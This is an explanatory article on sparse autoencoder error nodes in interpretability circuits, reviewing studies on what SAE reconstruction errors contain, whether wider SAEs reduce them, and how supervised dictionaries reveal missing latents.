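*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* objects that including error nodes in circuits favors bad SAEs. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error, so a circuit that includes the error node needs fewer latents to reach the same faithfulness.

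Suppose a task depends on ten signals, each responsible for a tenth of the metric. The better SAE in the table has a latent for each signal. The worse one has latents for four and leaves the other six in its reconstruction error, and the empty one has no latents.

| SAE | Nodes needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9 | Share of the circuit's effect from the error node | Best faithfulness without the error node |
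|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 9 | 0% | 1 |
| Worse | 4 | 67% | 0.4 |
| Empty | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The empty SAE has the highest faithfulness of the three for a given number of nodes, even though its circuit explains nothing. Fewer than 100 nodes recover most of Pythia-70M's performance on agreement, but this finding is less impressive because some of those nodes are error nodes, each of which is a whole vector.

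Marks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say comparing an error node with a neuron is unfair because the error has many dimensions, so they also plot faithfulness without error nodes. They noticed that circuits from better SAEs had a smaller share of their total effect in the error nodes, and they suggest using that share to measure SAE quality. In the table, this share ranks the three SAEs correctly.

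The Gemma 9B researchers avoid error nodes by using only four SAEs. If each SAE preserves 90 percent of a signal, as in the earlier example, four would preserve 66 percent and 26 would preserve 6 percent. Their small but faithful circuits show that some tasks don't need error nodes, but they leave the steps between the SAEs unexplained.

Leaving out the autoencoder's reconstruction error can also offset the omission of a latent. If the error adds 1 to the metric and a suppressing latent subtracts 1, a mask trained to match the model's metric could drop the latent too, because the two omissions cancel.

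The objection is a good reason not to rank circuits by node count when they include error nodes, but it doesn't justify leaving those nodes out of the analysis. Researchers can keep them and report the circuit's faithfulness with the error nodes, its faithfulness without them, and the share of the total effect that they carry. A reader could then tell a small circuit that explains a task from one that mostly passes the activation along.

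### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that SAE errors are surprisingly predictable, so they contain more than random noise. They studied openly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector and tested it on held-out activations.

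The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variance. An error can be predictable because the SAE doesn't represent some direction at all. In the agreement example, the error is exactly the part of the activation that encodes grammatical number, which a linear map can copy.

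The predicted error is not just a result of SAEs making every reconstruction slightly too small. The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was around 0.5.

Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that a linear map can't predict. A threshold could produce some of it. If a latent switches on only above 0.5, a value of 0.4 goes entirely into the error, while a value of 0.6 adds nothing to it, and no linear map can reproduce that jump.

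To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error differ, researchers trained a new SAE on each part, using the error of one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new SAE left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54 percent for the linear part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer properties that a better SAE could learn. The differences are small, though, and the new SAE still explained 41 percent of the nonlinear part's variance, so it evidently found some structure there.

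Both parts matter to the model's performance, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size. The loss was measured on general text, so this result doesn't show how much either part contributes to any particular task.

### Whether larger autoencoders help

Wider SAEs have smaller errors, but most of the reduction was in the linear part. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance in wider SAEs with the same number of active latents. At other layers it fell somewhat, although there were few SAEs to compare. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced the nonlinear error but made the description less sparse.

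If the pattern in the middle layers continues, widening SAEs indefinitely would still leave some error. This agrees with an earlier result from Gao and colleagues, whose best fit for reconstruction error as a function of width included a constant term.

Larger SAEs have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. On a prompt where the error node has a large effect, a somewhat wider SAE may therefore not reduce that effect by much.

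Engels and colleagues tried two other ways to reduce the error. The first kept the decoder directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best activations. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

The second remedy is more useful for circuits. It predicts part of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer. The predictions explained 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of its nonlinear part. A circuit could therefore replace up to about a tenth of this error node with links to known latents, but the rest would remain unexplained.

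### Known properties without a latent

None of these measurements tests whether an SAE lacks latents for a particular known property. Chess makes such a test possible because the state of the board is known exactly. Shi and colleagues report results from a 2024 study led by Karvonen, which trained SAEs on a model of chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on identifying facts about the board with individual latents and 0.85 on reconstructing the board from groups of precise latents. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98 on both tests, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs turned only part of it into usable latents. The rest could be in the SAE error or spread over many latents that are hard to use separately.

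Artificial data removes some of this uncertainty. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the same setting, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The failure therefore depends heavily on the SAE's design, but explained variance alone wouldn't have shown how few directions the first two designs found.

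### Dictionaries built from labels

For a task whose relevant properties are known, researchers can build the directions themselves and use them as a benchmark. Makelov and colleagues did this for the task with two names in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by three properties: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for one value of a property, such as "the correct name is Mary", is the average activation over the prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

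$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \bar{a}_{\text{correct name = Mary}} - \bar{a}.$$

A prompt's reconstruction is the overall average plus the prompt's three directions. If the overall average is $(1, 1)$ and prompts with Mary as the correct name average $(3, 1)$, then $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 0)$.

An edit that changes the correct name from Mary to Anna subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with inserting the real activations from a prompt that had the new value. The model gave the same answer under both methods in more than 80 percent of cases, for every property and place in the circuit they tested.

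SAE latents did worse. Editing two to six latents in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a detectable effect, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These web-text SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with decoder directions fixed at random values. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, and most of the web-text SAEs had only 2 to 12 active latents, so better SAEs might narrow the gap.

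They also found a clear case of missing latents, which they call feature occlusion. One attention head in layer 10 uses both names to decide where to attend. Removing either name's directions from its query changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so the two matter about equally. But across a wide range of sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned good latents for many correct names but few repeated ones.

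The probable cause is that the directions for correct names were slightly longer than those for repeated names, so reconstructing them reduced squared error more. If one part has a length of 1.1 and another has a length of 1.0, reconstructing the first reduces squared error by 1.21 and reconstructing the second reduces it by 1.00. An SAE with room for only one would learn the first, even if both had the same effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the directions for correct names in the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for repeated names, as we would expect if length were the cause.

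No threshold would include those latents in a circuit. Someone who saw only the SAE circuit might conclude that the head uses the correct name and ignores the repeated one, but the ablation shows that this is false.

Supervised dictionaries can't replace SAEs in general, because someone has to know the relevant properties in advance. Makelov and colleagues found the choice of properties crucial even for this well-studied task. But researchers could use supervised dictionaries to examine an error node. They could build the directions for the known properties, remove them from the SAE error alone, and measure how much of the node's effect disappears. If most of it disappears, the SAE lacked adequate latents for those properties. If most of it remains, the model is also using something that the researchers haven't labelled.
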